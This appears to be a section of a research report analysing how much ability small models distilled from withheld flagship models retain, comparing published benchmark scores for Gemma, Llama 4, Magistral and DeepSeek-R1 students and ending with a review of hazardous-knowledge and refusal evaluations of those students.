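Busbridge and colleagues studied soft targets and expected their broader findings to hold for text written by a teacher, but did not test this. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 mathematics questions, and averaged each student's scores on five mathematics tests.

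One comparison used solutions from Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B. The other used two 32B teachers, one that wrote long reasoning traces that explore and backtrack, and one that wrote short, direct solutions.

| Student | Gain from the 72B teacher over the 3B teacher | Gain from long traces over short ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −3.5 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.8 | −7.1 |
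| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.3 | −3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +6.6 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +6.5 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.3 | +3.8 |

Li and colleagues concluded that models with up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from large teachers or long traces. In their results, the limit for large teachers is a little lower, since both 3B students did slightly better with the 72B teacher. The smallest differences mean little, because one of the five tests has 30 problems and another has 40, so a single problem on either can move the average by 0.5 to 0.7 points. The pattern is clearer for long traces, which hurt all five students up to 3B and helped all five larger ones.

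The experiment probably understates the value of a strong teacher. The researchers trained only on problems that both teachers had solved, which excluded the harder problems that only the 72B model could solve. This removed much of the difference in ability between the teachers, so the comparison mainly measures how well students learn from each teacher's way of writing. The training was also brief, with at most 7,500 examples and two passes through them, whereas DeepSeek trained its students on about 800,000 examples.

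Students' lack of knowledge may explain the problem better than their size. A 1.5B Qwen model already specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than the general 1.5B model. DeepSeek-AI's two smallest students were also mathematics models, which may be one reason it could train small students on R1's long traces. Traces from DeepSeek's distilled 32B model also affected the two 3B students differently. The Qwen student averaged 33.5, well below its 39.4 with the 3B teacher, while the Llama student reached 33.3, its best result with any single set of solutions.

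The best-scoring model isn't always the best teacher for larger students either. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on what makes good training data for reasoning. In most of them, the researchers fine-tuned the same 7B Qwen model on 31,600 examples and changed one step of the data preparation. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Qwen team, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests the student was meant to do well on.

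They then had QwQ-32B write 1.2 million examples, and the resulting 7B student averaged 55.3 over 12 tests. DeepSeek's own 7B student of R1 averaged 42.9. The two students also had different starting models, questions and amounts of data, so the gap doesn't measure the teachers alone. But it shows that a developer with a mid-sized public teacher could outperform an early student of a flagship by improving the rest of the recipe. One effective change was to enlarge the training set by sampling up to 16 answers per question. Filtering out bad answers brought no significant improvement.

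QwQ-32B is smaller than R1, but the two models use similar amounts of computation per token because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. The result is therefore good evidence against choosing a teacher by its test scores, but weaker evidence that a much smaller teacher is enough.

### Ways to narrow the gap

One solution is to mix easy and difficult material. Li and colleagues trained the Qwen 3B student on 20% long traces and 80% short ones, and its average rose to 45.9, compared with 40.3 for long traces alone and 43.4 for short ones. Mixing solutions from the 72B and 3B teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8, about six points more than either teacher alone. The strong teacher's text was therefore useful in a mixture, even though the student gained almost nothing from it by itself. The student trained on long traces wrote answers of about 3,400 tokens on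 average and sometimes repeated itself without stopping. With the mixture of long and short traces, it wrote about 1,250 tokens and still tried alternative approaches.

Another approach changes the teacher during training. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, sort the training problems from easy to hard, for example by the number of steps in a worked solution. They divide the sorted list into as many parts as there are teachers, using the weakest teacher for the easiest part and the strongest for the hardest. They report that this works better than ordinary distillation, and better than only sorting the problems or only changing the teachers.

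Their evidence for the underlying idea is modest. They trained a 0.5B Qwen student on the easiest or hardest fifth of GSM8K, with teachers of three sizes, and tested it on the full test set.

| Teacher | Student trained on easy problems | Student trained on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.2% | 42.4% |

The 3B teacher was best for easy problems and the 7B teacher for hard ones, as Cao and colleagues predicted. But the results with these two teachers differ by less than one standard error in both columns (about 1.4 percentage points, given the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set). The table is stronger evidence that the 1.5B teacher was too weak, and it shows no clear harm from even a teacher 14 times the student's size.

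Researchers can also change the student. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that students stop benefiting from larger teachers partly because they can't do enough computation. Recurrent computation runs a model's layers more than once, so the student can do more computation per token without storing more parameters. If this works, a released model's file size will be a poorer guide to how much it could have learned from a flagship.

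It is less clear how much the capacity gap matters in practice. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the gap exists but questions whether the usual tests reflect the conditions in which people use these models. It also cautions against applying results on soft targets directly to written traces.

### What a flagship adds for students of 2 to 30 billion parameters

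A developer that has a withheld flagship, can train for trillions of tokens and wants to publish models with 2 to 30 billion parameters probably doesn't need the flagship as a teacher for the smallest of them. In the scaling-law example, the best of the three teachers for a model like Gemma 3 4B had about 7 billion parameters, and after 4 trillion tokens even that teacher added nothing. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 3B students scored at most 1.6 points higher with a 72B teacher than with a 3B one. Google's test is the main reason for doubt, because it suggests that a larger teacher works better in long training, but its "large" teacher was not necessarily a flagship.

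A strong teacher should matter more for students near 30 billion parameters. Busbridge and colleagues found that larger students need better teachers to beat ordinary training. For a student like Gemma 3 27B, trained on 14 trillion tokens, the best teacher under their formulas has roughly 300 billion parameters and the same amount of training, while a 40B teacher would give worse results than ordinary training. These figures are far outside the range of the experiments, and even the best teacher would lower the loss by only about 0.01 nats. The trend toward needing better teachers is more reliable than the exact figures, and it fits the results on reasoning traces, where Qwen's 32B student gained 6.5 points from the larger teacher and 13.7 from longer traces.

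A 30B student of a flagship is therefore more likely than a 3B one to be a model that outsiders could not have produced. How much more likely depends on which public teachers exist, and open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters are now available.

Choosing a mid-sized teacher doesn't rule out a contribution from the flagship, because that teacher may have been distilled from the flagship. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained their teacher assistants this way, from a larger teacher, and Google's smaller Gemini models also learned from larger ones. Such a chain might pass on more than direct distillation would, since each model learns from one that is only moderately stronger.

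[^const]: The published values are $A = 2243$, $B = 24181$, $\alpha = 0.321$, $\beta = 0.637$, $\gamma = 0.764$, $c_0 = 2.549$, $c_1 = 522.6$, $d_1 = 1.315$ and $f_1 = 0.090$.

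## Score gaps between withheld flagships and released students

Developers publish benchmark scores for many more models than anyone has trained in controlled comparisons. These scores show how close a student came to a flagship on each ability, but not how much the flagship contributed to that result. The gap varies greatly by ability, and the same student can nearly match a flagship in mathematics but be far behind it in recalling facts.

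### Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* compares Gemma and Gemini models on ten tests. Google hasn't named Gemma 3's teacher, so this section uses Gemini 2.0 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, as a stand-in. The baseline here is Gemma 2 27B.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Retention | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.6 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 97% | 92% |
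| HiddenMath (Google's held-out mathematics problems) | 14.8 | 60.3 | 65.2 | 92% | 90% |
| FACTS Grounding (answers based on a supplied document) | 62.4 | 74.9 | 82.8 | 90% | 61% |
| Bird-SQL (database queries) | 46.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 92% | 61% |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.4 | 29.7 | 36.0 | 83% | 60% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.9 | 67.5 | 79.1 | 85% | 48% |
| Global MMLU-Lite (knowledge in many languages) | 68.6 | 75.1 | 86.5 | 87% | 36% |
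| GPQA Diamond | 34.3 | 42.4 | 64.7 | 66% | 27% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 10.0 | 44.3 | 23% | 2% |
| MMMU (questions about images) | – | 64.9 | 72.7 | 89% | – |

Retention is between 83% and 97% for eight of the ten results, so the share of the gap closed separates them much better. For example, retention is 92% on both HiddenMath and Bird-SQL, but Gemma 3 made much more progress on HiddenMath, where Gemma 2 had only 23% of Gemini's score, compared with 79% on Bird-SQL.

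GPQA Diamond needs a correction, because each question has four options and a model that knows nothing should still get about 25%. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $g$ of guessing right. Its score is then $k + (1-k)g$. Solving for $k$ and dividing the student's value by the teacher's gives

$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s-g}{t-g} = \frac{42.4-25}{64.7-25} \approx 44\%.$$

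On this estimate, Gemma 3 27B answers 23% of the questions correctly without guessing, and Gemini 2.0 Pro answers 53%. The correction lowers retention from 66% to 44% but leaves the share of the gap closed at 27%. It is approximate, since models can often rule out one or two options and sometimes give no valid answer. Gemma 3 1B scored 19.2%, below the score expected from guessing.

GPQA Diamond also has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Gemma 3's gain of 8.1 points over Gemma 2 might be mostly luck, and the true share of the gap closed could be anywhere from nothing to about half. SimpleQA has over 4,000 questions, so the near-zero share there is much more reliable.

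Gemma 3 27B closes the largest share of the gap on MATH and the smallest on SimpleQA with either stand-in for the teacher. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it closes 95% of the gap on MATH, 31% on GPQA Diamond and 4% on SimpleQA. With the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, the shares are 108%, 33% and 5%. If the real teacher was a Gemini model from about this period, it probably had a similar lead over Gemma 3 27B in factual recall.

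### Mathematical method and stored facts

The other Gemma models suggest why mathematics and recall differ so much: a better training recipe greatly improved a small model's mathematics but hardly changed how many obscure facts it knew. Gemma 3 4B scores 75.6 on MATH, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 2 27B, a model nearly seven times its size. On SimpleQA, however, it scores 4.0 to the larger model's 9.2. SimpleQA scores rise with size in both generations: 2.8, 5.3 and 9.2 for Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and 2.2, 4.0, 6.3 and 10.0 for Gemma 3 at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion.

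A mathematical method such as substituting one variable for another is useful in many problems, so a student will practise it in thousands of training examples. The birthplace of a minor politician may appear in only a few documents, and nothing else the student learns will help it recall that fact. Each such fact takes up some of the student's limited capacity and requires its own training examples.

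The training signal adds to this difference. A teacher's probabilities convey a fact only where predicting the next word depends on it. If no page in the student's training data mentions the politician, the student can't learn the birthplace from the teacher's probabilities, even if the teacher can state it correctly. A developer could have the teacher generate text stating millions of facts, but a small student would still have to store them.

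A model can also partly make up for weak mathematics by writing more steps, but it usually can't work out a fact such as a birthplace that way. DeepSeek's models are good evidence because they share a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports SimpleQA scores of 20.1 for the base model, 24.9 for the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 and 30.1 for R1. From V3 to R1, the AIME 2024 score doubled from 39.2 to 79.8, while the SimpleQA score rose by only 5.2 points.

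The pattern is similar among Google's withheld models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 99% as high as 2.0 Pro on MATH, 93% as high on GPQA Diamond and 67% as high on SimpleQA. Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 90% as high as 1.5 Pro on MATH and 35% as high on SimpleQA. The recall gap therefore probably comes more from the smaller models' size than from anything Google did to hold back Gemma.

Some of Gemma 3's gain in mathematics came from reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, rather than from a teacher. No comparable training exists for facts a model has never learned. SimpleQA probably also exaggerates the loss of everyday knowledge, because OpenAI chose questions that its own models often got wrong. On MMLU-Pro, which covers more standard academic material, Gemma 3 closed nearly half the gap.

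Not all reasoning necessarily transfers easily. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to separate questions that mainly need recall from those that need multi-step reasoning. Across 11 medical and biological benchmarks, including parts of GPQA, it put only 32.8% of the questions in the reasoning group. Models consistently did worse on those questions. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, scored 44.8% on them and 56.9% on the recall questions. Mathematics may be unusual because developers can generate and check so many solutions.

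Thapa and colleagues also point out that a model can look up missing facts, but search helps much less with clinical reasoning. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, search raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam from 19.5 to 26.5 for the 31B model and from 8.7 to 17.2 for the 26B mixture-of-experts model. A student with good methods and poor recall may therefore be more capable in practice than its SimpleQA score suggests, if its user has a search engine and the facts are public.

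### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Llama 4's teacher, Behemoth, is known, but its scores come only from Meta. VentureBeat reported Meta's figures as 73.7 on GPQA Diamond and 82.2 on MMLU-Pro. Hugging Face (2025) published scores for both students, Maverick and Scout, and for two older Llama models that can serve as baselines. Maverick scored 69.8 on GPQA Diamond and 80.5 on MMLU-Pro, while Scout scored 57.2 and 74.3. Of the older models, Llama 3.3 70B scored 50.5 and 68.9, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 49.0 and 73.4.

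| Student and test | Retention | Share of gap closed from Llama 3.3 70B | Share of gap closed from Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick, GPQA Diamond | 95% (92% corrected for guessing) | 83% | 84% |
| Maverick, MMLU-Pro | 98% | 87% | 81% |
| Scout, GPQA Diamond | 78% (66% corrected for guessing) | 29% | 33% |
| Scout, MMLU-Pro | 90% | 41% | 10% |

Maverick scores close to Behemoth on both tests with about a fifth of its total parameters. Scout has as many active parameters as Maverick but only about a quarter as many in total, and it is much further behind Behemoth. This fits the idea that storing more knowledge takes more total parameters, though Meta may also have distilled the two models differently. Scout's share on MMLU-Pro is 41% or 10% depending on the baseline, so a precise figure would not be very informative.

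Meta codistilled Maverick from Behemoth during pre-training, but most of Maverick's lead over Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro came during post-training. Maverick led by 1.3 points before post-training (62.9 to 61.6) and by 7.1 points after it (80.5 to 73.4). Better post-training may therefore account for much of the apparent transfer from Behemoth. Behemoth may still have helped Maverick score slightly higher than Llama before post-training with about a twenty-fourth of its active parameters.

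On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, Behemoth was also close to DeepSeek-R1, whose weights were already public. R1 scored 84.0 on MMLU-Pro, slightly above Behemoth, and 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, slightly below. VentureBeat's comparison shows a much larger gap in R1's favor, 90.8 to 82.2, but R1's figure is from the easier MMLU test. R1 wrote long reasoning traces before answering, so it needed more computation per question.

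Meta ran the tests behind these Llama 4 scores, as *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes. *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025) gives independent results from Vals AI, a company that tests models on both public and private questions. Maverick ranked fifth of 27 models on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which supports Meta's claims about public tests. But it ranked 28th of 34 on a private tax test and 37th of 54 on contract law, and Scout ranked 32nd and 43rd on the same two tests. Maverick averaged 67.0% overall, compared with 74.7% for DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version, which Meta had described as comparable to Maverick on reasoning and coding.

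One explanation is that Meta had optimised Llama 4 for well-known benchmarks, or that some of their questions had leaked into its training data. Another is that the models were weak in law, tax and medicine. Maverick came last of 32 on MedQA, a widely used public set of medical questions that Vals AI groups with its private tests. Leaks can't easily explain a poor result on a public test, so weak subject knowledge probably contributed. Nobody outside Meta could run the same private tests on Behemoth, so it is unclear whether the teacher shared these weaknesses.

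Meta also advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which may have differed from the published weights, so the score is not a reliable measure of the released student.

### Magistral Medium and Small

Mistral's two models are easier to compare because Mistral tested them in the same way, with up to 40,000 tokens per answer on AIME and LiveCodeBench and 32,000 on the other tests. It also published scores for a baseline trained by reinforcement learning alone, which differs from Magistral Small mainly in not using traces from the teacher. The scores below are from *Magistral*.

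| Test | Baseline | Magistral Small | Magistral Medium | Retention | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.8 | 70.7 | 73.6 | 96% | 63% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 62.8 | 64.9 | 97% | 84% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 46.4 | 55.8 | 59.4 | 94% | 72% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 50.3 | 94% | 63% |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 96% | −30% |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 102% | No gap |
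| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.1 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 71% | 10% |

The student closed most of the remaining gap in competition mathematics and programming, and it scored higher than its teacher on MATH-500. It closed almost none of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam, where many questions require specialised knowledge. The GPQA result means little because Medium led the baseline by only two points.

The 24B checkpoint with no reasoning training scored 32.2 on AIME 2024 and 22.7 on LiveCodeBench v5. From that baseline, Magistral Small closed 93% of the gap to Magistral Medium on AIME and 90% on LiveCodeBench, but those shares include the effect of Small's own reinforcement learning as well as distillation.

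These high retention figures don't show that small models can generally match flagships. Medium's starting model scored only 26.8 on AIME 2024 before reasoning training, so the teacher didn't begin with an advantage over the 24B checkpoint in competition mathematics. Mistral hasn't published Medium's size, and it may not be many times larger than its student.

### DeepSeek-R1's students by size

R1's six students range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, so retention can be compared across sizes. The GPQA Diamond figures are corrected for guessing.

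| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 36% | 86% | 26% | 19% |
| Qwen 7B | 70% | 95% | 57% | 52% |
| Llama 8B | 63% | 92% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen 14B | 87% | 97% | 81% | 73% |
| Qwen 32B | 91% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama 70B | 88% | 97% | 87% | 86% |

MATH-500 is too easy to separate the larger students. On the harder tests, retention rises steeply up to about 14 billion parameters and more slowly after that. The 70B Llama model scores higher than the 32B Qwen model on GPQA Diamond but not on AIME, perhaps because its extra parameters help more with scientific knowledge than with mathematics. Their pre-training also differed, so size may not be the only reason.

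Retention is not meaningful for DeepSeek-AI's Codeforces results, because a programming rating has no natural zero. The 32B student's rating of 1691 is 83% of R1's 2029, but under the usual rating formula, the 338-point gap means the student would be expected to beat R1 only about 13% of the time.

The students learned from an earlier version of R1, presumably the checkpoint that had finished the first stage of reinforcement learning. That checkpoint scored 74.0 on AIME 2024, and the 32B student scored 72.6, which is 98% of the checkpoint's score and 91% of the final R1's. On GPQA Diamond, after correcting for guessing, the student scored 81% as high as the checkpoint and 80% as high as the final R1.

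DeepSeek-AI also fine-tuned its large model on the same data as the students. That model scored 78.1 on AIME 2024, 64.6 on LiveCodeBench and 71.2 on GPQA Diamond, ahead of the 32B student by 5.5, 7.4 and 9.1 points. These gaps measure what DeepSeek-AI lost by fine-tuning a smaller base model on the same text. The gap was largest on GPQA Diamond, the most dependent of the three tests on scientific knowledge.

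The version of Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone is the best available baseline. Measured from that baseline, the distilled 32B model closed 78% of the gap to R1 on AIME 2024, 66% on LiveCodeBench and 43% on GPQA Diamond. These shares follow the same order as Gemma 3's, even though the companies used different models and training signals. DeepSeek-AI published no SimpleQA scores for the students, so its tables don't show whether recall fell as much as it did in Gemma 3. Anyone with the hardware could test this, because both R1 and its students are public.

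### Gemma 4 and longer tasks

Gemma 4 31B scores 89.2 on AIME 2026, 84.3 on GPQA Diamond and 19.5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Google gives scores on these tests only for Gemma models and has not disclosed whether Gemma 4 had a teacher. Gemini 3 is a reasonable stand-in for a teacher because Google linked the two families in its publicity, but comparisons between Gemini 3 and Gemma 4 rely on tests that different people ran.

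The maximum score of 100 limits how large some of these gaps can be, even when the teacher's score is unknown. Gemma 4 31B retains at least 89% of any teacher's score on AIME 2026 and, after correcting for guessing, at least 79% on GPQA Diamond. On Humanity's Last Exam, it is only guaranteed to retain 19.5%, so a flagship could score several times higher.

LLM Stats' *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Gemma 4 31B* (2026), which collects published results, shows the Gemini model ahead on all five tests that have scores for both, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B scored 85.2, or 95% of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 90.1. Vals AI's *AIME* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 98.1%, about nine points above Gemma 4's AIME 2026 score. That gap is only a rough estimate because the two tests may use different years' problems and allow different amounts of reasoning.

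Gaps may be wider on agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Google's table allows a cleaner comparison between two Gemma 4 models that Google tested together. One is a dense model with 31 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion, of which only 3.8 billion are active. Neither is known to have taught the other.

| Test | 31B | 26B mixture-of-experts | Smaller model's score as a share of the larger's |
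|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 82.3 | 98% |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 75.0 | 76.0 | 101% |
| Tau2, retail customer service | 86.4 | 85.5 | 99% |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 69.3 | 43.0 | 62% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 8.7 | 45% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 36.0 | 14.0 | 39% |

The models are almost equal in mathematics and science but far apart on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests difficult command-line tasks. They are also level on two of the three customer-service tests, so a gap doesn't always appear when models use tools. Task length and difficulty probably matter more.

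Small differences in reliability can become large over many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, and any mistake ruins the task. On a single step, the weaker model retains 98% of the stronger one's success rate. On a task with 50 steps, their success rates are about 61% and 22%, so the weaker model retains only 36%. Real models can often recover from a mistake, which reduces the effect.

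The testing company Artificial Analysis also found Gemma 4 relatively weak on such tasks. In April, it gave the 31B model 39 points on its Intelligence Index, three fewer than Qwen3.5 27B, and attributed the difference mainly to agentic performance (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* lists scores of 36.4% on Terminal-Bench Hard and 0.0% on the later Terminal-Bench 4.0.

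A score of zero reveals little about the gap unless the teacher does much better on the same test. The best evidence that Gemini does comes from an earlier version, Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Gemini 3.1 Pro set the state of the art on that version and on several other agentic tests. How far it leads Gemma 4 on long tasks is uncertain, but the gap is probably larger than in competition mathematics.

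### Leaked questions, test settings and saturated tests

Training on a test's questions inflates a model's score. This can happen to the student or the teacher, so retention can be too high or too low. The Gemma Team removed known test questions from Gemma 3's training data but acknowledged that some risk remained. Newer tests reduce this problem. Magistral Medium scored 8.7 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, and Magistral Small scored 7.9 points lower, so retention barely changed. The scores may have dropped because the 2025 problems were harder, because the 2024 problems had leaked, or because Mistral used AIME 2024 to choose a checkpoint. None of these seems to have helped the student much more than the teacher.

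Different testers can also get quite different scores from the same weights. Epoch AI, a research institute, collected scores for models small enough to run on home computers. DeepSeek-AI reported 62.1 on GPQA Diamond for its 32B student, and Epoch AI lists 62.0. But for the 14B student, DeepSeek-AI reported 59.1 and Epoch AI lists 48.0. Using the lower figure would reduce the 14B student's corrected retention from 73% to 49%. Mistral's score for Magistral Small was also about four points above Epoch AI's figure.

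Google's scores for Gemma 4 31B hold up better in independent testing. Artificial Analysis measured slightly higher scores than Google did on GPQA Diamond (85.7) and Humanity's Last Exam (23.6), but its score on the telecom test (59.9) was nearly ten points below Google's. Longer tasks seem more sensitive to the tester's software and settings.

Score gaps also depend on how much each model reasons. Google DeepMind compared Gemma 4, which reasoned before answering, with Gemma 3 27B, which it labels "no think". The jump from 20.8 to 89.2 on AIME 2026 therefore partly reflects the extra reasoning, so Gemma 3 is a poor baseline for estimating what a teacher contributed.

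A small model can also come much closer to its teacher's performance if users give it more attempts at each question. DeepSeek-AI's 7B student averaged 55.5% on AIME 2024 with a single attempt, compared with R1's 79.8%. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, the student got 83.3% and R1 got 86.7%, a gap of one problem out of 30. The student's score therefore rose from 70% to 96% of R1's. Majority voting helps only where answers are easy to compare, and it multiplies the computation needed for each question.

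When the best models score close to 100% on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and even weak students appear to retain nearly all of the teacher's ability. Vals AI stopped running AIME on new models for this reason. On MATH-500, the 32B student got 97% of R1's score but made about twice as many errors. A student can look much weaker on harder tests. Artificial Analysis gave Gemma 4 31B 39 points on one version of its index and 4 on a later version. The two versions use different tests, so the drop doesn't mean that the model got worse or that it fell another 35 points behind Gemini.

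### Measuring the gap in time

The gap can also be measured by how old a flagship is when a small open model matches it. Google called Gemma 3 27B comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it had introduced about a year earlier. On the ten tests in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Gemma led on two, tied on one and trailed on seven. It led in mathematics but scored 42.4 to 1.5 Pro's 59.1 on GPQA Diamond and 10.0 to 24.9 on SimpleQA. It was closer overall to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which it beat on seven tests.

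Gemma 3 27B did better when people compared the models' answers. On Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), it had a preliminary rating of 1338, against 1302 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1380 for Gemini 2.0 Pro. At a 42-point gap, voters would be expected to prefer Gemma 3's answer to 2.0 Pro's about 44% of the time. Gemma 2 was rated 1220, so Gemma 3 closed 74% of the gap between its predecessor and 2.0 Pro. Voters seldom test knowledge of obscure facts, where Gemma 3 was weakest, so these ratings may not reflect that weakness.

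How long a released small model takes to catch up with a flagship depends on the ability being tested. In Epoch AI's data, Gemma 3 27B narrowly beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, 16 months after that version's release. On Chatbot Arena, it overtook the May 2024 version of GPT-4o after ten months. DeepSeek's 32B student overtook the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond after three months, although that version of Claude didn't write long reasoning traces.

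In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real-world use may be somewhat longer.

Larger open-weight models trail closed models by less time. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer delays for some abilities, such as six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

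These estimates compare open models with the best closed model from any company, not students with their own teachers. Many of the open models may have had no withheld teacher, and their developers could have caught up through better data, reinforcement learning or distillation from public models. The delays are most useful for judging how long withholding a flagship keeps its abilities from the public. If other open models would match a flagship within a year, a student distilled from it mainly makes some of those abilities public sooner.

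## Tests of which dangerous abilities, safeguards and hidden traits pass on

A developer who withholds a model for safety reasons usually worries about particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. General benchmark scores are a poor guide to these abilities because it is unclear how much dangerous tasks depend on method versus factual recall. Distillation might also lose the teacher's safeguards or pass on unintended traits.

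### Tests of hazardous knowledge in Gemma

Google tested Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards with multiple-choice questions. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the questions on chemical hazards came from Macknight and colleagues and the rest from an internal Google dataset. The Gemma Team concluded that the models' knowledge in these areas was low, but did not publish the scores, the number of questions or a definition of "low".

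A low score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't pick the right answer from a list probably can't produce it unaided, while a high scorer may still be unable to guide anyone through a long procedure. But a test of recall could easily miss the danger from a model like Gemma 3, because users can look up the facts it lacks. Anyone can also train the public weights further on hazardous material, so testing the released model doesn't measure the worst case. Without the teacher's score on the same questions, outsiders can't calculate how much hazardous knowledge the student retained.

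Google also had human raters judge Gemma 3's answers to many adversarial requests, and reported few violations of its safety policies. This measures how often the model gives prohibited answers rather than its underlying ability to help with dangerous tasks. Google kept the set of tests short partly because it treats thorough tests of a stronger model as reassurance about weaker ones. It also expected Gemma 3 to have a negligible effect on overall risk, because larger open models were already available.

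Google published less about Gemma 4. The safety results in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* and Google DeepMind's model card cover only content such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. Both report "minimal policy violations" in tests without safety filters, but neither gives figures or a result on weapons-related knowledge. Google says Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, so it may have tested weapons-related knowledge without publishing the results.

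Gemma 3's result can't be assumed to hold for Gemma 4, because Gemma 4 31B scores about twice as high as Gemma 3 27B on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's risk levels for cyberattacks and loss of control from those of the teacher model. So there is little public evidence on whether these students acquired the abilities that would justify withholding a flagship.

### Refusals in DeepSeek-R1's students

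The main safeguard inside a model is its training to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested this in all six of R1's published students. The researchers, from the telecoms company China Unicom, asked risky questions in Chinese about discrimination and violations of social values. They compared each student with the instruction-tuned version of the same small model, which Qwen or Meta had trained as a chatbot.

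| Model | Refused: chatbot version | Refused: R1's student | Harmful answers: chatbot version | Harmful answers: R1's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.1% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
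| Average | 60.7% | 59.4% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

The students refused slightly less often on average, but they also gave fewer harmful answers. The percentages imply that the test had 463 questions, so each refusal rate has a standard error of about two points, and most of the differences in refusals are small by comparison. The decline is clearer on discrimination, where all six students refused less often than the chatbot versions (24% against 30% on average). On a separate multiple-choice test of recognising discriminatory content, average accuracy fell from 69% to 54%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that distillation harms safety, but their refusal figures alone support only a small effect.

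The comparison also isn't quite a before-and-after test, because DeepSeek-AI started five of the six students from pre-trained models that had not been through chatbot training. Those five had few trained refusals to lose and had to learn to refuse from DeepSeek-AI's 800,000 examples. After distillation, they refused nearly as often as the chatbot versions. Only the 70B Llama student started from an instruction-tuned model. After distillation, it refused slightly more often and gave half as many harmful answers, although it refused fewer discrimination questions.

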